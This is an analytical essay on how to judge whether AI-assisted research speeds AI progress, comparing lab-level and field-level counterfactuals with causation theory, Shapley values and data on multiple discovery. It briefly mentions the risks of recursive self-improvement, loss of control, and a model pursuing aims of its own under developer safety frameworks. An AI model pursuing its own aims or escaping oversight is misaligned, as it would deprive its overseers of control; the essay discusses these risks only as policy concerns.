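# Lab-level and field-level counterfactuals: does an AI-assisted discovery speed up AI progress if a rival would soon have made it?

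## The question and the background it needs

AI companies use their own AI systems to help with research on the next ones. Some have published rules under which they take stronger precautions once that help dramatically speeds up AI progress. Deciding whether it has requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the researchers had worked without the AI. The result of that comparison is different for one company than for all AI companies together.

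A made-up case shows the difficulty. In April, researchers at one laboratory, working with their AI model, find a training method that gets the same results with a third less computing power, and they keep it secret. In July, a rival publishes the same method, which its own staff found independently. The first laboratory's researchers estimate that, on their own and without the AI, they would not have found it until the following January.

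Whether the AI sped up AI progress, and by how much, depends on the comparison. Counting to January, it saved the first laboratory nine months. But without the AI, the laboratory would have learned the technique from a rival's paper in July or soon after, so the saving was only about three months. Everyone else got the technique in July, as they would have if the first laboratory had not used AI, so it saved them no time. A company that has promised to act when AI speeds up progress needs to know which of these comparisons its promise refers to.

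### AI research, the companies that do it and the rules they set themselves

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a company runs enormous amounts of data through it on specialised chips for weeks or months, while a program adjusts the numbers to improve the output. AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making the next model better than the last. Researchers gather and clean data, change the model's internal layout or the procedure that adjusts the numbers, write and debug code, try ideas at small scale, and test the result.

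Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks this work down into its inputs. A better technique acts as a "compute multiplier". The technique in the made-up case has a multiplier of 1.5, because a given stock of chips now does what used to take one and a half times as many. "Effective compute", Cotra's measure of overall capability, is the computing power in the training run multiplied by all the multipliers found so far. Finding new multipliers takes researchers' labour and a separate supply of computing power for experiments. AI can replace much of the labour but not the chips.

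A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains models among the most capable in the world. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most AI research happens inside such companies, so outsiders and policy makers struggle to tell how fast it is going.

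Several frontier developers have written safety frameworks, in which they name the dangers they will watch for in their own models and set out what they will do about them. These frameworks are usually built around capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability (such as being of real help to someone making a biological weapon) at which stricter safeguards are required. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it many times. Under the October 2024 version, the company had to tighten its security, or its controls on how people could use a model, when the model reached certain thresholds.

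An AI R&D threshold applies the same device to research. Under Anthropic's policy in early 2026, crossing its threshold would have required the company to describe the most pressing ways a model might pursue aims of its own and explain what it had done about them. Anthropic rewrote the policy later that February. Luisa Rodriguez says in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the company now plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold.

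No one can directly measure whether a model has crossed such a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Why developers treat fast research as a danger

AI companies exist to improve AI, yet they list quick improvement alongside biological weapons as a risk, largely because it leaves less time for safety work. Before a company relies on a new model, its staff have to test it, look for hidden flaws and build ways of monitoring it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. All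 of this takes weeks or months. If new models arrive every three months instead of every six, developers have half as long to check each one, and as Rodriguez points out, a less thoroughly checked model then helps build its successor.

AI can also speed up safety work, which reduces the time pressure to the extent that it helps. But extra calendar time still seems useful. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said the delay helped the company move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

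A feedback loop is also possible, in which a better model does more of the research, so the next model comes sooner and does even more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. The loop could equally slow down if chips for experiments run short, or if the remaining ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

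At the end of November 2026, according to The Straits Times, Amodei thought that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to soon. Anthropic therefore adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, but he argues that the shorter wait at least keeps Anthropic from immediately using a new model to develop the next generation.

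Another worry is that AI-assisted research could concentrate power in one company. A research team normally grows by hiring, which is slow and visible to rivals. A company whose AI does the research can multiply its labour with chips it already owns, and it can keep its best model unreleased. If this went far enough, the company would have abilities in, for example, hacking or weapons design that no competitor or government could match, or perhaps even know about. This worry rests more on argument than on evidence, and unlike the worry about testing time, it depends on rivals not finding the same techniques soon afterwards.

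### Putting progress on one scale

Saying that progress has doubled requires a measure of capability. The obvious candidates are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but any single benchmark goes out of date quickly. It can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that models improve so fast that they spend very little time in between.

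Epoch's remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It gives each model one score, which combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation. For every model Epoch estimates a capability C, and for every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The three go together like this:

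expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model at 140 on the index should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and a model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

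Under this formula, each extra point on the scale multiplies a model's odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor (e^α), wherever the model starts. Ten points multiply the odds by about eight on ARC-AGI and by a little over two on WeirdML. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

If we plot the score of each new leading model against its release date, the slope of the line through the points is the rate of progress in points per year. If a developer's best score rises from 130 to 145 in one year and from 145 to 175 in the next, its rate of progress has doubled from a baseline of 15 points a year to 30. Epoch's method does not build such an acceleration into the scores, because it uses only benchmark results and makes no assumptions about release dates or computing power.

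Reading a steeper line as acceleration still takes some care. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection Rodriguez reports, points out that an unusually large training run tends to bring a one-off jump in ability. For a while, a line drawn through such a jump looks much like one that has become permanently steeper, and only results from later models can settle which it was. "Twice as fast" also means twice as fast on this particular measure, which covers tasks that someone can grade. And we can't infer from the steeper line alone that AI help caused it, because more chips, a hiring spree or a lot of new data could have the same effect.

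Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, called AECI, which can also score its unreleased models. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. AECI and ECI scores can't be compared directly because too little data connects the internal results with the public ones.

### Productivity, pace and lead

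People who say AI is "speeding up research" may mean any of several things. One is productivity, the amount of research a person gets done in a day. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, uses the term "researcher uplift" for the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has risen. He cautions that code is a poor measure of it because coding is only part of the job, so a team that produces several times as much code has not necessarily done several times as much research.

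Pace is how much capability a laboratory, or the whole field, gains per unit of time. It rises by much less than productivity does, because labour is only one input. Cotra asks how much more productive researchers must become for capability to grow twice as fast if computing power grows no faster than before. If half of the growth in effective compute comes from bigger training runs and half from better techniques, techniques must improve three times as fast to double the total, because the contribution from training runs doesn't change (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). If techniques supply two-thirds of the growth, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra estimates roughly 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

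Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and experiment compute matter about equally in finding techniques, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model. Discoveries then rise with the square root of labour, so the required speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in techniques, somewhere between four and nine times. The figure is higher if experiments matter more than labour. It also applies only at the start. The easy discoveries are made first and later ones take more work, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months it might have to be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

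By the same arithmetic, the productivity gain that staff report in a survey can be accurate and still be larger than the resulting gain in the rate of AI progress. Researchers who are four times as productive find techniques twice as fast, and if techniques supply half of the growth in capability, their laboratory's models improve only one and a half times as fast. Readers of Anthropic's policy noticed that a sentence about the rate of progress could refer to either researchers' productivity or growth in capability. In April 2026 the company reworded it to mean growth in capability.

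A lead is the number of months by which one developer is ahead of the next, and it can shrink even as every developer speeds up. Suppose one lab is five points above its rival on the ECI and both gain 15 points a year. The lead is four months. If AI doubles the pace of both, the gap is still five points, but the rival now gains five points in two months, so the lead falls to two months.

In the made-up case, the AI plainly made the first laboratory's researchers more productive and gave them a lead of about three months on one technique. It is harder to say how much it sped up anyone's progress, because the technique would have arrived in July anyway. Faster progress leaves less time for testing, whoever causes it, while the concentration of power depends on the size of the lead. If every developer finds the same techniques at about the same time, they all have less time for testing, but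 none gets far ahead of the others.

The question became pressing in November 2026. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an outside study of how much AI was speeding up research at one company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in its stock-market prospectus that it had met its own AI R&D threshold, basing this judgement on the models it expected to build and on its "overall rate of progress".

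## What would have happened without the AI: the lab-level and field-level answers

Suppose two labs, A and B, are looking for the same training technique, and both use AI in their research. A finds it in month 10 and B in month 12. Without AI, A would have needed until month 16 and B until month 18. A lab that reads about the technique in a rival's paper can copy it in one month.

How many months AI saved depends on whose AI we imagine removing, A's alone or every laboratory's, and on which date we compare. A lab-level counterfactual uses the month in which A has the technique, and a field-level counterfactual uses the month in which anyone first has it. This gives four comparisons, one of which has two answers, depending on whether A could have copied B.

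| Who goes without AI | Whose date | With AI | Without it | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | A's own, if A could not copy B | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Only A | A's own, if A could copy B | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Only A | First anywhere | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Every lab | A's own | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Every lab | First anywhere | 10 | 16 | 6 |

If only A gives up AI, its researchers would need until month 16 to find the technique themselves, but B, still using AI, finds it in month 12. If B publishes, A can have a working copy in month 13, so A's AI saved it only three months. The field gets the technique in month 12 instead of month 10, a difference of two months. If every lab gives up AI, A is still first, but not until month 16, so both A and the field get the technique six months later than with AI.

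Someone at lab A can therefore truthfully say that AI saved the lab six months, while a critic can truthfully say that the lab's use of AI advanced the field by two months.

All of these comparisons hold everything else fixed, including the number of researchers and chips. In practice, a company without AI would probably hire more people and could run experiments on the chips that now run its AI assistants, so it might do a little better than month 16.

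Estimates of researcher uplift apply at the lab level. Kwa concluded from the growth in Anthropic's code that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' effective output by the second quarter of 2026, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. His estimate does not account for what rivals were about to find.

Some of these dates are also more certain than others. Months 10 and 12 are on record, at least inside the two labs, but months 16 and 18 are guesses about something that never happened. METR (2026), reporting on a survey of AI usage, warned that there are reasons to doubt people's answers to counterfactual questions like these. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's benefit than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that AI helped less than it seemed to.

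Pointing to a rival is appealing partly because we need only the date of B's actual discovery to work out that A's AI saved the field two months. We don't have to guess how A's researchers would have managed without the AI. But B's actual date can also mislead, as we'll see.

### Why the losses do not add up

If only A gives up AI, the field gets the technique two months later. If only B gives it up, the field loses no time, because A still finds the technique in month 10. If both labs give it up, the field gets the technique six months later, so adding the two separate delays, which gives only two months, understates how much time AI saved the field.

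The missing four months run from month 12 to month 16. Either lab's AI was enough to save them, so they would still have been saved if only one lab had lacked its AI.

The gap can be much larger with more labs. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early language model, and release it freely. The first release is enough to do all the damage. Each person can correctly say that the other nine would have done it regardless, so each person's counterfactual harm is zero. The total is therefore also zero, even though the ten people together caused real harm.

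Philosophers have spent decades on cases like this. Many of them start from the idea, described in Collins, Hall and Paul's *Counterfactuals and Causation*, that one event causes another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. The best-known theory built on this idea is David Lewis's, published in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later revised it substantially because of doubts about how it handled causes with a backup.

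Andreas and Günther give a standard example in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window. The rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. Since the window would still have broken without Suzy's throw, or without Billy's, the simple counterfactual theory implies that neither throw caused the break. In cases like this, called overdetermination, an outcome has several sufficient causes, so removing one changes little or nothing.

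In another version of the story, Suzy's rock hits the target first, and Billy's flies through the space where the target used to be. Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, calls this preemption and keeps "overdetermination" for ties, though other writers use "overdetermination" for both. He thinks it may be unclear whether to call both throws causes in a tie, or neither. When Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw clearly broke the target and Billy's did not, even though his would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

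A was two months ahead of B, so this is a case of preemption rather than a tie, with B as the backup. Hitchcock (2007) notes that philosophers have widely taken such cases to show that one event can cause another even if the second doesn't depend on the first. So even if B would have found the technique, that doesn't show that A's AI played no part in the discovery.

As a remedy, Lewis borrows a test that L. A. Paul proposed in 1998, which counts something as a cause if the effect would have come later or not at all without it. Under this test, Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle in Lewis's example would have broken slightly later without it. A's AI is also a cause, since the first discovery would have come two months later without it, but Billy's throw and B's AI are not.

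Lewis saw a problem with this, because almost everything slightly changes when an event happens. Even the gravity of a distant planet slightly alters the path of a rock. His answer is that some causes make more difference than others, and we can ignore the negligible ones. For AI research, this means it is more useful to estimate how many months sooner progress came because of a discovery than to say only whether the discovery sped it up.

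Unlike Billy, whose rock hits nothing, B still finds the technique in month 12 if A keeps quiet, and can use it. B's AI didn't change the date of the first discovery, but it gave B the technique six months sooner.

### How the law handles a backup cause

Courts often decide what caused a harm with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails in the same way as the simple philosophical theory. If two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, the test implies that neither person caused the loss.

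The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed an alternative in 1985. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains that he defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). To apply the test, we list conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, then remove one. If the rest are no longer enough, the one we removed was a cause. One fire, dry timber and the absence of a fire brigade are together enough to burn down the house. Without the fire, the other conditions are not enough, so that fire was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other fire, so both were causes. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, wrote that most scholars saw Wright's analysis as an improvement on the classic account by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

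We can apply the test to the technique if we state the outcome precisely. If the outcome is "someone has the technique by month 12", A's researchers, chips and AI were together enough to produce it, but the researchers and chips would not have been enough without the AI. The same holds for B, so the AI at both labs counts as a cause. If the outcome is "someone has the technique by month 10", only A's AI counts. Under this test, a lab's contribution can count even when another lab is a backup, but the test doesn't measure how many months that contribution was worth.

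Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, also separates what caused a harm from who is legally responsible for it and who should finally pay. The distinction matters when a defendant points out that the victim would have suffered the same loss anyway. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* discusses this as a limit on liability, under which the defendant's act is still a cause of the harm. A developer could likewise accept that its AI produced a discovery but argue that it owes no extra precautions, because rivals would have left the world in the same position. This claim about what the developer ought to do needs a separate defence.

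### Dividing six months between two labs

We need another method to divide the six months among the labs so that their shares add up to the total. Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group produces among its members. We imagine the labs adopting AI one at a time, note how much each one adds when it joins, and average each lab's additions over every possible order.

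Write v for the number of months by which the first discovery comes earlier than month 16 when a given group of labs uses AI. With no labs in the group, v is 0. With A alone it is 6, with B alone it is 4 (B finds the technique in month 12), and with both it is 6. If A adopts AI first, it adds six months and B then adds nothing. If B adopts it first, B adds four and A adds the remaining two. The averages are:

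A's share = ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 4) = 4 months

B's share = ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 2 months

A quicker calculation gives the same result. Either lab's AI could have brought the discovery forward from month 16 to month 12, so the labs split the credit for those four months equally. Only A's AI could have brought it forward from month 12 to month 10, so A gets all the credit for those two months.

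According to Sempere, this is the only method that meets a few conditions. The shares must add up to the total, and members who contribute equally must get equal shares. The order in which members join must not matter, and someone who never makes a difference must get nothing. Under these conditions, Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time, each get half the credit. Both would get none if we counted only what the world would have lost without each of them.

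One of Sempere's charity examples has the same structure as the case of A and B. The Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. If it had spent nothing, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, money that it cannot use for anything else. Removing the foundation therefore reduces spending on nets by $500,000 and removing the department changes nothing, so the two effects add up to only half of the $1 million spent. The Shapley values are $750,000 for the foundation and $250,000 for the department, which gets credit because it was ready to pay.

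These figures divide credit for a past discovery and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Suppose A's managers want to know how much later the field would get the next such technique if A stopped using AI. The answer is two months if B keeps using AI and six if B has stopped too. A's Shapley value of four months is the average of these and is wrong in both situations. B's share is two months, even though B's use of AI changed nothing for the field given that A was using it.

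The shares also depend on how many labs we count. If we add a third lab, C, with the same dates as B, A's share falls from 4 months to 3⅓, and B and C get 1⅓ each. If A alone gave up AI, the field would still lose two months. Sempere finds the same effect in an example where a small charity sends out reminders for a vaccination campaign. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if he counts the government as one body, and for about 45,000 if he counts it as ten. The method can still be useful for sharing out praise or blame, but someone deciding whether AI research is going too fast needs to know the dates, which a fair division of credit does not supply.

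### "Someone would have found it anyway"

A developer that wants to play down its AI's effect can point out that a rival found the same technique two months later. The argument cannot start if no rival was close, and how often one is close is a matter of evidence. But even with a rival two months behind, several more things have to be true before we can conclude that the AI hardly sped up progress:

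- The rival would have found the technique at that time without AI.
- The rival would have let others have it.
- Having the technique early did not bring forward anything else.
- The rival's researchers would have spent their time in the same way whatever the first lab did.
- The rival did not get the idea, or the motivation, from the first lab.

B found the technique in month 12 with the help of its own AI, and would have needed until month 18 without it. So saying that B would have found it "anyway" means "even if A alone had given up AI". If nobody had used AI, the field would have waited until month 16. Leading developers' rivals are often in B's position. For example, the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI also reports strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

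The two labs might depend on the same AI, as happened with two cryptography papers whose authors had used the same model. If B's researchers were renting A's model, neither lab would have AI help without it. The field would then lose six months, even though B looked like an independent backup.

A can copy B only if B publishes the technique or it leaks. If B keeps it secret, A without its AI would have to wait until month 16, so the AI saved A six months instead of three. Developers do hold back this kind of information. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

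Secrecy also affects when other labs get the technique. Suppose another lab, D, is not looking for the technique but copies whatever its rivals publish. If A publishes its discoveries and B does not, D has the technique in month 11. Without A's AI, B would find it in month 12 and keep it secret, A would find it in month 16, and D would have it in month 17. So D gets the technique six months earlier because of A's AI. If instead A keeps its discoveries secret and B publishes, D has the technique in month 13 with or without A's AI. In both cases, A's AI makes the first discovery by any lab two months earlier, so the date of that discovery alone is a poor guide to when most of the field can use a technique.

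Suppose others build on the technique to develop a second one, which takes another eight months. With A's AI, the second technique arrives in month 18. Without it, the work starts from B's discovery and finishes in month 20. Everything else that depends on the first technique also arrives two months later without the AI.

The two months gained from the first technique don't grow into a longer lead over time, but they can be worth more in capability later on. Two months of progress is 2.5 points on the ECI when models gain 15 points a year, and 5 points when they gain 30. The two months can also disappear. If the next technique needs a new kind of chip that won't be available until month 24, it will arrive in month 24 either way. To know which happened, we would have to look at what researchers did with the first technique before the rival found it.

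If A publishes in month 10, its team can start new work at once, and B's team can do so in month 11, after copying the result. Without A's AI, B's team would have been busy until month 12 and A's until month 13. A's AI freed three months of A's team's time and one month of B's. Whatever the teams do with that time is a gain that the date of the first technique does not reflect.

Sempere's bed-net example shows how much this can matter. When the aid department had no other use for its money, removing the foundation meant losing $500,000 worth of nets. If the department could do half as much good with the money elsewhere, the foundation's contribution would rise to $750,000, because it also freed the department's money for that other use. Researchers don't always have something equally useful to move on to. They may lack chips for experiments, or start on a problem that a third lab is about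 to solve. Still, it would be odd to assume that a whole team's time is worth nothing once a rival has beaten it to a result.

We can infer from B's discovery in month 12 what would have happened without A's AI only if B was not responding to A. Researchers can learn a lot from an announcement that something works, even without the details. Suppose B had set the problem aside, returned to it only after A's announcement, and would otherwise have found the technique in month 15. Then A's AI brought the first discovery forward by five months, although the labs' discoveries were only two months apart. Without its AI, A would not have gained by copying B, because it would have had B's technique working in month 16, when its own researchers would have found it anyway.

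Anthropic appears to take this possibility seriously. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish defends the redactions partly by arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

An announcement can also have the opposite effect. B's researchers might give up their search after reading A's paper, so that no second discovery appears even if they were a week away from it. In both cases, dated records of B's experiments would help more than publication dates alone, because they would show whether the work was already under way when A announced its result.

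### One discovery or a faster pace

So far this concerns a single technique, but the developers worry about pace, which depends on what happens repeatedly.

Suppose A finds a useful technique every 16 months without AI, in months 16, 32 and 48. If AI speeds up only the first search, the dates become 10, 26 and 42. A stays six months ahead of where it would have been, but its later searches take as long as before. If AI shortens every search to ten months, the dates become 10, 20 and 30. A gains six months by the first technique, twelve by the second and eighteen by the third, and its pace rises by 60 percent. The first discovery comes in month 10 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether AI has sped up the later searches too.

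Ord's point about one-off jumps comes up again here. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the scores of the company's unreleased models, which METR was able to include, rule that out. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from roughly twofold to 1.4-fold when models from other labs are included.

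METR's twofold figure, as Mowshowitz quotes it, compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, so it does not by itself answer any of the four comparisons. METR separately concluded that probably more than half of the change was due to AI.

Even when a rival is close behind, a short delay on each discovery can also add up to a real difference in the field's pace. Suppose A and B start searching for each new technique as soon as either has found the previous one, and everyone learns of it at once. With AI at both labs, a new technique arrives every 10 months, or twelve in ten years. If only A gives up AI, B finds one every 12 months, which makes ten. If both labs give it up, one arrives every 16 months, which makes seven or eight. B would have found each technique only two months later, yet A's AI raised the field's pace by a fifth. This very simple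 calculation is enough to show that the effect is possible, but it assumes that A always wins and that nobody's luck varies. A proper model of several labs searching at once is more complicated.

The argument holds only if B was already on its way to the technique, did not rely on A's work or A's model, and would have published. In that case, A's use of AI brought the first discovery of the technique forward by about two months. A still can't conclude that AI did little for the field, since B may have needed AI too. Nor are the two months negligible if A gains them again on each later technique.

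## How often the same discovery is made more than once

If only one lab gives up AI, the lab-level and field-level answers differ only when someone else is close behind on the same discovery, as lab B was behind lab A. For about a century, sociologists and economists have collected evidence on how often this happens.

### The lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had apparently made independently. Scholars now call these multiples, and they call a discovery made by only one person or group a singleton. For example, Galileo and three others discovered sunspots in 1611, and Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen in 1774.

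Ogburn took the list as evidence that an invention becomes very likely once the necessary knowledge and tools exist. He thought that once people had the boat and the steam engine, someone would probably combine them. He was less sure about the wheel, which people seem to have invented in only one place. But he did not think a list of inventions made only once would prove much, because nobody needs to reinvent something already widely known.

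Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, proposed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (*Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that singletons, discoveries made only once, need a special explanation. Part of his evidence came from unpublished work. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other scientists later made them again. If Cavendish had published them, they might have looked like singletons.

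According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also argued that scientists' concern to be first shows that singletons are really multiples, cut short because one scientist made the discovery before the others could. Scientists who hide early results or rush into print presumably think a rival is close. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) adds that the theory of multiples is itself a multiple, since writers had kept rediscovering it for centuries.

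Merton also cautioned in the 1963 paper that we usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the problem and failed. A discovery that is almost certain with fifty teams searching might be doubtful with two. He therefore warned funders against cutting all "wasteful duplication", because if they paid only one team to work on each hard problem, some problems might go unsolved. The same caution applies to AI, where only a few companies train frontier models.

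### Discovery as a matter of chance

Multiples could be common even if no particular discovery is inevitable. If a thousand blindfolded people each pointed at random to one of a thousand apples on a tree, the average apple would have one person pointing at it, but many would have none and some would have several. The people stand for researchers and the apples for possible discoveries, so the apples with two or more people pointing at them are the multiples.

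The number of people per apple closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many chances to occur and each is unlikely to succeed. If the average number of finders is μ, the probability that a possible discovery has exactly k finders is:

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With a mean of 1 finder per possible discovery, the probability of no finder is e^(−1), or 36.8%, and the probability of exactly one is also 36.8%. That leaves 26.4% for two or more. Since 63.2% of possible discoveries get made, the share of these made more than once is 26.4 / 63.2, or about 42%. With a mean of 2, it is about 69%.

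| Average number of finders | Nobody finds it | One finder | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 42% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 59.4% | 69% |

The historian of science Derek Price suggested this model, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested it. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, Simonton reports that in his 1978 study the Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in how many people shared each discovery, both in Merton's collection and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that the lists may miss a great many multiples, especially those with few finders, and that a large proportion of possible discoveries are never made. In a 1979 study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he found the most support for chance as the explanation, followed by the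 idea that discoveries are "in the air" at a certain time.

The lists leave out discoveries with only one finder and possible discoveries that nobody made, but we can still estimate the mean number of finders, μ, if we assume that the number follows a Poisson distribution. The number of discoveries with three finders divided by the number with two is then μ/3. By a rough count, about 90 of Ogburn and Thomas's entries name two finders and about 35 name three, so μ is a little over 1. A little under half of all discoveries made would then have more than one finder, and nearly a third of possible discoveries would have none.

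This estimate depends heavily on how complete the list is. If Ogburn and Thomas had missed half of the pairs but none of the triples, the mean would be about 0.6, and only about a quarter of discoveries would be multiples. The model also assumes that every discovery has the same average number of finders. If a few famous problems attract many researchers and most attract almost none, the curve could fit the famous ones well, but that would tell us little about the rest.

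### Problems with counting multiples

Critics of the lists object that "the same" discovery is often only a similar one. Ogburn and Thomas were aware of this problem. They credited both Kant and Laplace with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's and Harvey's contributions seemed too different.

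A stricter definition would shorten the list, but the field-level comparison only requires that the second discovery would have done the same job as the first. If B's training method differs from A's but saves the same amount of computing power, the field could have used B's instead, yet a strict definition might not count the two as the same discovery. A loose definition might count two labs that published the same idea, even if only one has made it work on a large model.

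The time between discoveries also matters, and it varies widely within the list. Two scientists liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Both count as multiples, but someone who wants to know whether a rival would have found a technique by next year should treat them very differently.

Another objection to these lists is that historians write about successes, and mostly about famous ones. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that the lists show only that the same discovery can be made more than once. To find out how often this happens, we need to start with all the discoveries in a field and count how many were made independently by someone else.

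The lists may also contain too few multiples. Researchers often drop a project when someone else publishes the answer, so the second discovery never appears. Others publish without noticing that they are repeating old work. Kolata (2006), in *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered*, describes researchers who showed how an investor choosing at random could beat professional stock pickers, then learned that others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s. The statistician Stephen Stigler told Kolata that this happens in every scientific field.

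### Rates in papers and patents

Clancy reviews several attempts to measure how often scientists make the same discovery. In 1966, Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether another scientist had ever published their result first, which researchers call being scooped. Sixty-three percent said it had happened at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. These figures are compatible, because a scientist who faces that risk on each of forty projects has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

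Hill and Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, a team normally submits its finished model to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had completed similar work before learning about each other, including those that published second. They found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer between 1999 and 2017. This method captures many of the losing teams that would otherwise be missed, but not those that gave up before submitting a model.

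Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that later papers also used, 197 (5.6%) were introduced by several papers in the same year. Those papers' authors may have independently seen the use of an idea from another field. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is probably closer to 2 or 3%, partly because the same author could have written more than one of the papers.

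Bikard searched for "paper twins", pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million medical and biological papers. The papers in a pair were usually similar in wording and close in date, and journals often published them back to back. That is fewer than four pairs per 10,000 papers, but we can't treat this as the rate of multiple discovery, because Bikard could detect a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and he had the full text of at least three papers that cited both. Most papers may not meet those conditions.

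Patents seem to give a much lower rate. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could open an "interference" to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period and finds that even if every decision involved a true multiple, the rate would be only 0.02%. But this leaves out inventors who never applied for a patent.

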